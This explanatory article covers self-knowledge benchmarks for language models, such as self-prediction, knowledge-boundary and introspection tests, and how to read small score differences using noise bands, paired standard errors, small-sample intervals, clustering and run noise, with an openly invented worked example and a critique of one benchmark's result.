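# Self-knowledge benchmarks for language models: the limits of one model, one judge and few measurements, and how to read small score differences

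## What a self-knowledge benchmark measures and how its score is made

A self-knowledge benchmark tests how accurately a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describes itself. Researchers ask the model what it knows, what it can do or how it will behave, and compare its answers with a record of what it actually knows, can do or does. Nobody can observe a model in every situation where it will be used, and long tasks with many steps are especially expensive to test. If a model's descriptions of itself were reliable, developers could use them for situations they haven't observed.

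"Knowledge" is defined here by behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, count a model as successful whenever its report agrees with its observed behaviour, whether the report draws on some access to the model's own workings, a cue in the question, or general knowledge of how chatbots behave. Such agreement does not establish privileged access, which would require the model to know things about itself that an outside observer with the same information could not work out. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed twelve models the exact questions of nine behavioural tests and asked them to predict their own results. The predictions correlated with the models' real behaviour at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the same models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation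 was 0.28. A model can evidently describe itself better than chance while knowing very little that is particular to it.

### The main kinds of question

The simplest test of self-knowledge is to ask a model whether it can answer a given question. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models expert-level exam questions, then showed each question again in a separate conversation and asked: "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" A model earned the point if it said yes and had answered correctly, or said no and had answered wrongly. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also required a reason for a refusal. Models could answer, output "Data Uncertain" if the question lacked necessary information, or output "Model Uncertain" if the question was sound but too hard for them. A fixed answer key can't contain "Model Uncertain", because a question counts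 as too hard for a particular model only once that model has failed it.

A model can also forecast its success as a probability, rather than a yes or no, before it attempts a task. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), the model was told to estimate "how likely you are to answer this problem correctly in a single direct attempt" and not to start solving it. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gave a 70% chance. They discriminate well if the model gave higher probabilities to the tasks it then solved than to those it failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut collected forecasts on 1,140 Python programming tasks and had the same models attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, yet most did better than chance at telling apart the tasks they could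 and could not solve. The same forecasts can therefore score poorly or fairly well, depending on which property the researchers measure.

Other questions are about how the model would behave. Blandfort and Pawar described a situation, such as a user insisting that a correct answer is wrong, and asked the model in how many "out of 100 situations like this" it would give way. Zeng and colleagues used nine question formats, including one about whether a small change to a prompt would change the model's answer. The predictions in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) include whether the model will refuse a question and which associations it will produce. Some items in the Situational Awareness Dataset are narrower. In examples on Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page, the model must predict the single word it used to continue a fragment of text.

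Finally, researchers can ask about an internal state, which is something in the model's computation that doesn't have to appear in its text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" The experimenters know the right answer because they add the numerical pattern for a concept to the model's internal activity on only some of the trials.

AwarenessBench groups many different tests under one name. It contains 14,381 samples in fifteen parts, seven of which concern the model itself or its own thinking. The table includes six of those seven.

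| Part of AwarenessBench | What the model has to do | What the researchers compare it with | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Monitoring | List the conditions it used to solve a puzzle | The conditions that the solution requires | 200 |
| Meta-Evaluation | State its confidence in an answer, from 0 to 100% | Whether the answer was correct | 453 |
| Meta-Reporting | Rate statements about its own thinking from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always) | No record | 18 |
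| Knowledge Boundary | Say whether it can solve a problem | Whether it solved the problem | 453 |
| Minimal Self | Answer questions such as "Do you need to eat three meals a day to live?" | A key that reflects what AI systems are | 1,456 |
| Self-Recognition | Tell its own text from a human's | Who wrote each text | 600 |

For the remaining part, Self-Image, the researchers asked personal questions, such as one about a favourite ice cream flavour, ten times each and scored how consistent the answers were. Consistency is reasonable to measure, but the score does not compare the answers with the model's behaviour. Meta-Reporting also lacks this comparison. Li and colleagues treat high self-ratings as evidence of good metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), although a model that overrates itself would produce them too. A model can pass Minimal Self using general knowledge of AI systems.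 Knowledge Boundary and Meta-Evaluation fit the behavioural definition best, because in both the researchers compared a statement about the model's ability with that model's own results.

### Why accuracy and consciousness are separate matters

A model can be good at solving problems but bad at recognising which ones it can't solve. Ren and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematical problems. The version without extended reasoning solved 78.9% of the answerable problems and scored 84.8 out of 100 for recognising the ones beyond it. The reasoning version solved slightly more, 80.0%, but scored 0.0 for recognition. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, found a similar gap in AI agents, which can call on external tools such as search engines. They asked each agent which tools a task required, and separately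 observed which tools it used. On tasks that required none, the model Qwen3-Max succeeded 95.98% of the time but scored only 15.52 out of 100 on the combined measure of stated and actual tool use, because it named and called tools it did not need. On tasks that were impossible without tools, success and self-knowledge were closely related, so the gap depends on the kind of task.

A model can also score high because its behaviour is easy to guess. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that changes its answer on only 5% of the items and can therefore score 0.95 by predicting "no change" every time. To correct for this, they subtract the score of a dummy predictor, a rule that ignores the individual item and, for example, always predicts the most common outcome. The best of the 18 models they compared beat the dummy predictor by 0.147, out of a theoretical maximum of 1. The Knowledge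 Boundary score in AwarenessBench has no such correction, so a model that fails most of the questions scores well by always answering "no".

The score also partly reflects ordinary knowledge. To predict whether its answer will be correct, a model needs some idea of the correct answer, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that no amount of access to its own workings could provide that. A model doesn't need to know a correct answer to predict whether it will call a forbidden tool.

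Comparing a model's forecast with a record shows whether the forecast was right, not whether the model is conscious, since a system without any experiences can make correct forecasts. Li and colleagues present awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness because many researchers consider it a prerequisite, but they also recommend telling the public clearly that present models are not conscious. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) states explicitly that its measure of honesty about uncertainty does not observe internal knowledge states. The injection experiments come closest to such states, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes only that some models have a functional awareness of their internal states, and that this awareness is "highly unreliable".

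A model's statements about itself should be treated with caution, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it introspective, and can produce convincing talk about an inner life from that material alone. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by scoring models' choices instead of their statements. In one game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate whose skill it has already seen, so playing well depends on some usable signal of its own confidence. Ackerman found such a signal in recent models, but it was weak and varied between sets of questions.

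### From one item to a score

In one benchmark item, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, a short programming exercise and collected five solutions. A checking program found that one of the five called certain built-in Python functions, a rate of 0.20. In a separate query, they asked the model how probable it was that its code would call such a function, and its forecast was 0.92. The mark for the item was 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the observed rate, or 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², which is about 0.48. The benchmark score is an average of many such marks.

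Several of these steps would give different results if repeated. The researchers drew the exercise from a larger pool of items (the benchmark's individual questions or scenarios), and other items would have been easier or harder to forecast. The model's reply also depends partly on chance, because a language model normally picks each next fragment of text at random from the more likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Li and colleagues set it to zero for the tests of knowledge, where they wanted the most stable results, and still asked each question five times to average out the remaining randomness. *Blind Spots* (2026) used the mean of five success forecasts per task, collected at a temperature of 1.0. The record varies too, since it comes from a sample of the model's behaviour.

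The backend is the model version being tested, together with the service that runs it and its settings. Small changes to the backend can alter what a researcher is measuring. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of their questions with its reasoning mode on but refused it with the mode off. They treated the two settings as separate models. They also logged the exact name, settings and query dates for each model they tested, because companies change their services over time.

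Marking adds its own variation to scores in only some benchmarks. When the answer is a letter, a number or a fixed phrase, a program can compare it with a key and give the same mark every time. The Situational Awareness Dataset mostly works this way, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. So do most of the formats in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, and the tool-use scores of Qwen3-Max came from a formula that compares two lists of tools. Ren and colleagues used a rule to pick out refusals and another language model to mark the attempted answers.

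A language model that scores answers is called a judge. Researchers use one when answers are free text, as they often are when a model describes its own habits. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), the judge received five predictions about a model's peculiar behaviour and a description of the real behaviour, and had to decide whether any prediction matched. It was told to be charitable, for example by counting "archaic servant" as a match for "Victorian butler". Two judges could follow those instructions faithfully and still disagree about a borderline case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore lists the judge as a separate source of noise, alongside the selection of items and the randomness of the model's answers.

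The last step, averaging, involves no chance but does require choosing weights. The overall AwarenessBench score is the mean of four broad dimensions, each of which is the mean of its parts. Metacognition has three parts and self-awareness has four, so the benchmark's 14,381 samples do not count equally. The 18 statements of Meta-Reporting make up a twelfth of the overall score, while the 1,456 questions of Minimal Self make up only a sixteenth.

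### The statistical terms

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean of the marks is the share of right answers, p. The variance measures how much the marks scatter, and is the average squared distance between a mark and the mean. Here it equals p(1 − p), so it is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

A score from a limited number of items will usually miss the value that endless measurement would give. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. For n items that researchers drew independently of one another and marked right or wrong, a good estimate is

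standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the whole measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The formula works well unless there are very few items or nearly all the marks are the same. Many studies instead use a bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw random samples from their own results, allowing the same result to appear more than once, and recalculate the score for each sample. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those scores. *Blind Spots* uses 1,000 samples to calculate its intervals.

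Most benchmark studies compare conditions, such as two prompts or two models. The difference between their scores is called the score delta. In a paired comparison, both conditions use the same items, and researchers calculate the difference for each item before averaging. An item that is equally hard under both conditions contributes a difference of zero, so its difficulty doesn't give either condition an advantage.

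Blandfort and Pawar paired their comparisons by model and test. In one comparison, a model and an outside model each read the same record of the first model's past behaviour and predicted the rest of that behaviour. The model's predictions about itself were worse by 0.10 in correlation, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.19 worse. The interval excludes zero, which is evidence of a real disadvantage. For the comparison between "you" and "capable AI agents in general", the interval ran from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better, so the data are compatible with a small difference in either direction or with none.

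### An invented example: forty items and two prompts

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know how well one model forecasts its own behaviour. She writes 40 items. Each describes a situation, such as a customer demanding a refund that the rules forbid, and asks the model what it would do. She already has a record of what the model did in each situation. The forecasts are in free text, so one judge compares each one with the record and marks it right or wrong.

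She tries two prompts. The plain prompt contains only the situation and the question. The other invites the model to reflect, before it answers, on how it tends to behave. She does one run with each prompt, where a run is one complete pass through the items under one condition. Both runs use the same items, record and judge.

The model gets 26 of 40 forecasts right (65%) with the plain prompt and 30 (75%) with the reflection prompt. The invented results for the individual items are as follows.

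| | Right with reflection | Wrong with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with plain prompt** | 21 | 5 |
| **Wrong with plain prompt** | 9 | 5 |

The reflection prompt left the mark unchanged on 26 of the 40 items, improved it on nine and worsened it on five. The net gain is four items, so the score delta is 10 percentage points. The plain prompt's score of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 50% to 80%. The reflection prompt's score of 75% lies inside that interval, but each interval describes one score alone. The researcher wants to know whether reflection helped, which depends on the difference between the two scores on the same items.

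## The noise band, and why few items make it wide

In the invented example, the reflection prompt scored 10 percentage points higher than the plain prompt on the same 40 items. Even if reflection made no real difference, the two scores would rarely come out equal. A different set of 40 situations would have suited one prompt slightly better or worse, and the model's answers also vary somewhat from run to run. The noise band is the range, centred on zero, into which 95% of measured deltas would fall if there were no real difference:

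noise band = 0 ± 1.96 × standard error of the delta.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre.

### The standard error of a delta

These calculations usually start from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, took formulas long used in other experimental sciences, adapted them to language-model benchmarks, and recommended reporting a standard error beside every score. The practice has spread slowly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

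If two conditions use different items, their errors are independent and their variances add up:

unpaired standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² ).

In the invented example, the standard error is 7.5 points for the plain prompt's score and 6.8 points for the reflection prompt's score. The standard error of the difference between them is 10.2 points, so the noise band is about ±20 points.

The researcher can do better with a paired comparison, because both prompts used the same items:

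paired standard error = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n item-by-item differences. Nine of her differences are +1, five are −1 and 26 are 0. Their standard deviation is 0.59, so the standard error is 0.59/√40, or about 9.3 points. The noise band is about ±18 points, and her delta of 10 lies well inside it.

Pairing helped only a little here. When marks vary equally in both conditions, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation between the marks, which is only 0.18 in this example. (Miller gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, although the formula gives a half.) Pairing is still worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but it can't make up for a shortage of items.

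Right-or-wrong marks allow a shortcut. If b items improved and c worsened, the standard error, assuming no real difference, is √(b + c)/n. With 9 and 5 it comes to 9.4 points, nearly the same as before. The 26 items whose marks didn't change affect the result only by counting toward n.

The same counts allow an exact test that doesn't rely on the bell curve. If reflection had no effect, each of the 14 changed items would have been as likely to worsen as to improve. Chance alone would then produce a delta at least this large about 42% of the time, counting splits at least as uneven as 9 to 5 in either direction.

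Because the formula divides by √n, halving the band takes four times as many items. If the prompts kept changing the marks on 35% of the items, the band would be about ±9 points with 160 items and about ±37 with 10.

### Quantities that resemble the noise band

Several other numbers have similar names or similar formulas. The values below all belong to the invented example.

| Quantity | What it describes | Value |
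|---|---|---|
| Noise band | Deltas that chance would produce without a real difference | −18 to +18 points |
| 95% confidence interval | Real differences that fit the measured delta | −8 to +28 points |
| Standard deviation of the item differences | How much single items scatter | 59 points |
| Minimum detectable difference | Smallest real difference that this design would find 80% of the time | About 26 points |
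| Systematic bias | An error that every repetition would share | Unknown |

The confidence interval has the same width as the noise band but is centred on the measured delta. If both use the same standard error, the delta falls outside the band exactly when the interval excludes zero. The interval also gives the range of effects compatible with the researcher's data, which here runs from some harm to a large benefit from reflection, up to +28 points.

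The standard deviation of the differences stays at roughly 59 points however many items she adds, because it measures how much the differences vary from item to item. The "±" in a paper sometimes has no label to show whether it is the standard deviation or the standard error, and on 40 items the standard deviation is more than six times as large.

The minimum detectable difference is wider than the band because measured deltas scatter around the real difference. If reflection really improved the score by 18 points, about half of the measured deltas would still fall inside the band. A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 26 points here, to be detected 80% of the time.

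The band doesn't show systematic bias. If the judge were lenient with forecasts that sound thoughtful, the reflection prompt would gain a few points in every repetition. Adding a thousand items would then narrow the band, but the delta would still be wrong.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The factor 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed. Twenty items may be too few for this. A score on 20 items can take only 21 values, and if the true score is near 0 or 100%, scores cluster at that limit instead of forming a bell. The standard error is also estimated from the same few marks. If a model gets all 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 right, the interval runs from 85%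 to 105%, although no score can exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. In each of their simulations, they drew 100 true scores at random, generated 200 sets of marks for every score at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how many intervals contained the true score. Normal intervals contained it too rarely at every size. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. Resampling can't produce an outcome that the sample doesn't contain, so if all 20 answers in a sample are right, every resample also scores 20 out of 20.

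For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two intervals. The Wilson interval considers every possible true score, works out the standard error that this score would imply, and keeps the scores that lie within 1.96 such errors of the measured one. With p for the measured share and z for 1.96, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 right out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 right. The other recommended interval is Bayesian. It starts by treating all true scores as equally likely, updates on the marks, and takes the middle 95% of the result. Both intervals contained the true score about as often as they should, even for very small sets.

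Deltas are harder to judge, because the bell curve can make weak evidence look significant when few items change. Suppose reflection had improved four of the 40 invented items and worsened none. The delta would again be 10 points, but the shortcut formula would give a standard error of 5 points and a band of ±9.8, so the delta would lie just outside the band. The exact test gives p = 0.125, because four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight.

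In paired simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that every method they tried except their Bayesian ones fell well short of its stated coverage on small sets. Arawjo later tested more methods on sets of 15 to 100 items and found that the Bonett–Price interval had higher worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method and was much faster to compute. This interval adds one imaginary item to the improved group and one to the worsened group before applying the usual formula. For the invented 9-to-5 split, it runs from −9 to +28 points. Arawjo also recommends McNemar's test in its "mid-p" form, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. The exact test is conservative, and the mid-p version corrects for that, here lowering p from 0.42 to 0.30.

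Arawjo also strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap versions reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are adequate when their assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can easily tell in advance when a set of items is large enough, and they deliberately name no cut-off. They add that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large sets. The choice matters little for middling scores. The plain prompt's 65% has a normal interval of 50% to 80% and a Wilson interval of 50% to 78%. Better formulas mainly prevent absurd results near 0% and 100%, and they don't make a wide band much narrower.

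### What zero successes rule out

Extreme scores are common in tests of self-knowledge. A model may never admit that it broke a rule, or never notice a change to its own internal activity. If the true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a model has no successes, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%. This method is exact, but Bowyer and colleagues describe it as somewhat too cautious.

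For 20 trials the limit is 16.8%, so a model that never flagged its own mistake in 20 trials could still flag one mistake in six. For 400 trials the limit is 0.9%. The Wilson limits are similar, at 16.1% and just under 1%. Zero flags in 20 trials is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely flags its mistakes, but zero in 400 is fairly strong evidence if the trials are independent. Asking 20 questions 20 times each also gives 400 trials, but they rule out much less about other questions.

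### Items that resemble one another

Benchmark items often come in families, which statisticians call clusters. A researcher writes one situation and then changes the names, the amount of money or the tone of the customer. A model that can forecast its behaviour in one version can probably do so in the others, so each additional version adds less new information than an unrelated item would.

The size of the loss depends on the number of items per cluster, m, and on the correlation between results from the same cluster, ρ. The variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

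design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 40 invented items were eight situations in five versions each, and the differences between the prompts had a correlation of 0.5 within each situation. The design effect would be 3, so the 40 items would count as about 13 independent items, and the noise band would widen from ±18 to about ±32 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants, and recorded how much one small model's score varied. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within templates was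 about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Problems from the same source are not always so strongly correlated. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, 40 tasks from two software repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Researchers can correct for clusters after the fact. To compute Miller's clustered standard error, they sum the deviations from the mean within each cluster, square each sum, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. The result was three times as large as the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction needs a good number of clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals had only 85% coverage with ten templates. Applying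 a correlation estimated from earlier data raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

### What the items stand for

All these formulas treat the items as a random draw from a larger population of possible items, an assumption Miller makes explicit. One could object that a published benchmark is a fixed list. Anyone who repeats the test will use the same items, so the choice of items adds no chance variation to the score.

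Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers a benchmark on which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. The model scores 50% in every repetition, with no sampling noise, but the usual formula would still give a nonzero error. Ye regards the fixed list of problems as the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. If the problems represent a wider class of tasks, the right target is that wider class.

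*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two targets. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to them. Across 22 models and three benchmarks, the estimated scores were much the same under both definitions, but generalized accuracy had wider intervals because they include the uncertainty from which items happened to be in the benchmark. According to NIST's announcement of the report, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same score difference can therefore be significant under one definition and not under the other, and many papers never state which one they use.

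Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show how much depends on that choice. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and first calculated each model's interval as if its 495 answers were independent. That interval was about half as wide as it should have been for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on these 99. On roughly 80% of the problems, a model passed or failed all five times, so nearly all the variation was between problems. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the intervals for new problems correctly, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking were too close to separate.

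Some well-known benchmarks report only the narrower kind of interval, which holds the items fixed and covers only the variation between repeated attempts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 as examples, and notes that almost all claims based on evaluations are meant to hold beyond the items tested.

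This is especially true of self-knowledge benchmarks. A claim such as "reflection improves self-prediction" concerns situations outside the test, so its noise band should include item noise. Treating the items as fixed wouldn't help the researcher much anyway. Her band would be narrower than ±18 points, but with only one run per prompt she couldn't calculate by how much.

The objection does expose a weakness in the population view. The researcher wrote down 40 situations that occurred to her instead of drawing them at random from all possible situations. Zhou and colleagues concede that their own problems, the most recent ones on a website, weren't drawn at random either, and they call the population reading an idealisation. The noise band covers bad luck in a random draw, but not the systematic bias that results if her situations are mostly about angry customers.

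### The Metacognitive Probe

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models on five tasks of 10 to 24 items each. Three of the tasks had 12 items or fewer, which is below the minimum Arawjo's software requires to report statistics. In the headline result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the eight on one task about confidence, 88 out of 100, and the worst on another, 41. Oliveira presents this 47-point gap as evidence that a model can judge its certainty well in one setting and badly in another. The benchmark is labelled exploratory, and Oliveira published enough detail to check the gap item by item.

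The score of 88 comes from 24 questions that the model answered with a confidence from 1 to 10. It is a rescaled correlation between confidence and correctness, and a model with no correlation would get 50. As a check, Oliveira also calculated a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. Flash had the highest rank correlation of the eight models, 0.551, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80. (The formula that Oliveira names for the interval gives 0.19 to 0.78.) The true correlation could therefore be weak or very strong. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the lowest, 0.122. Even this difference is within the noise band for 24 items if the two models' results are treated as independent. The ranking also depends on the coefficient, since GLM-5 came last by rank correlation but fourth by the published score.

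Oliveira also aimed for human raters using the marking scheme to agree at least 90% of the time, and for Krippendorff's alpha to reach 0.25. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No task met both targets. On the task behind the score of 88, raters agreed 54% of the time and alpha was 0.02. A program marks the models, so this disagreement doesn't make their scores fluctuate. But Oliveira attributes the disagreement to ambiguous marking rules, so it is unclear how well a "correct" mark on that task corresponds to a correct answer.

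The score of 41 comes from 12 factual questions, on each of which the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The score starts at 100 and loses points for the squared distance between confidence and correctness. It then loses up to 20 points if the model's confidence hardly varies and up to 10 if its range is narrow. Flash reported 100 on eleven questions and 95 on the twelfth, so both penalties applied. Oliveira set the penalty thresholds after seeing the data from the same eight models, and advises others not to reuse them. Across nine combinations of thresholds, the gap ranged from 30 to 56 points.

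The program also marked two of Flash's correct answers as wrong, so it counted eight of the 12 as right instead of ten. It rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". Applying the published formula to the published answers gives the following scores.

| Marking of Flash's 12 answers | Score with penalties | Score without penalties |
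|---|---|---|
| As published, 8 right | 41 (gap of 47) | 67 (gap of 21) |
| With the two correct answers restored, 10 right | About 57 (gap of 31) | 83 (gap of 5) |

Oliveira puts the score without penalties at 60 instead of 67 and concludes that a gap of 28 points would remain. Either way, a large part of the headline gap comes from the penalties, and two marking errors account for another 16 or 17 points. With 12 items, changing one answer from wrong to right at full confidence adds more than eight points. The two tasks also use different scales, so even a gap of zero would have no clear meaning.

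Despite these problems, Flash's stated confidence barely varied on these 12 questions and was no lower when it was wrong. Oliveira goes further and warns that a system that passes answers to a human whenever confidence drops below 80 would never pass on Flash's wrong answers. This claim rests on four answers marked wrong, only two of which really were wrong. None of them had a confidence below 80, but by the Clopper–Pearson formula, zero out of four is compatible with up to 60% of Flash's wrong answers falling below that threshold, and zero out of two with up to 84%.

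Oliveira rejects measurement noise as an explanation for the gap because repeated runs of the deterministic models gave identical outputs. This rules out noise between runs for those models, but it doesn't show how Flash would do on 12 other questions. An earlier draft reported a 61-point gap between the same two tasks for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap shrank to 23 points under later versions of the tasks, and Oliveira withdrew the claim.

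## One run per condition

If the researcher in the invented example ran the plain prompt a second time, with the same 40 items and the same judge, the model would probably not get exactly 26 forecasts right again. Even if it did, they might be a different 26. This variation in a model's answers to the same item is called run noise. Item noise is the variation that comes from which 40 situations she happened to write. With only one run per prompt, her results contain both kinds of noise and she can't separate them.

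### Separating run noise from item noise

Each item has some probability, pᵢ, that the model's forecast earns a mark of 1. If p is the average of these probabilities, the law of total variance splits the variance of the marks into two parts:

variance of the marks = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The item part of the variance is the variance of the pᵢ, which is large if the model forecasts some situations much better than others. The run part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is large if the model could get many of the items either right or wrong. For right-or-wrong marks, the two parts add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the usual formula for the standard error of a score. In an example from Miller, the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the item part is 1/12 and the run part is 1/6, two thirds of the total.

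If the model answers each of n items K times, only the run part shrinks:

standard error = √( (item variance + run variance / K) / n ).

A single run can't show how large each part is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* says that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Two models could both score 26 out of 40 for different reasons. One might always forecast the same 26 situations correctly and fail on the other 14, so it would score 65% in every run. The other might have a 65% chance of being right on each item, so its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives both a standard error of 7.5 points because their single-run results are the same.

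The interval from a single run still includes run noise. The model answers each item separately, so random variation in individual answers adds to the spread of the 40 marks, and the standard error is calculated from that spread. An interval over items from one run is therefore about the right width for a claim about new situations.

It leaves out anything that shifts all the answers in a run together. For example, the company might update the model overnight, or its servers might be overloaded that afternoon. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates on coding tests seem to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has not measured this formally, but recommends running such tests at several times and on several days. Slow servers matter less for a short written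 forecast than for a coding agent with a time limit. An unannounced model update could affect either, and adding items to the same run wouldn't average out the effect.

A second run would let the researcher separate the two parts. Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the share of changed marks estimates the run variance. If ten of the 40 marks changed when she repeated the plain prompt (again an invented number), the run variance for that prompt would be 0.125. If the reflection prompt is equally variable, the run variance of the difference between them would be 0.25. Run noise would then make up about 70% of the total variance of her item-by-item differences, which is 0.35. For these 40 situations alone, the noise band would be about ±15 points instead of ±18. Even averaging endless runs of both prompts would leave a band of about ±10 points for new situations.

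An evaluator should compare repeated runs item by item instead of looking only at the overall scores. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated five runs on 100 items and estimated the run noise both ways. Estimates from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the marks on individual items.

### Temperature zero

A common way to reduce run noise is to set the temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in principle it gives the same answer every time.

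Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Fast servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. With software that gives the same result whatever the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. Settings that enforce this slow the server by about a third, and commercial services currently don't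 guarantee identical answers.

Temperature zero can still greatly reduce run noise. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, argues that the remaining variation is limited to the few items on which the model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about itself, a near-tie matters on only one or two tokens. If it reasons at length first, there are many near-ties, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

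This may explain why Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) saw no benefit from a temperature of zero in *ReasonBENCH*. They ran each reasoning method 30 times, and many of these methods call a model repeatedly. The middle half of the scores spread about as widely at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. On one question-answering test, the best method outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

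Even perfect repeatability would not make a single-run confidence interval narrower. In Miller's example, a model's probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4 because it depends only on the average score, which doesn't change. But repeated runs, which could have removed two thirds of the variance before the change, can't remove any of it at temperature zero.

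Wang found the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

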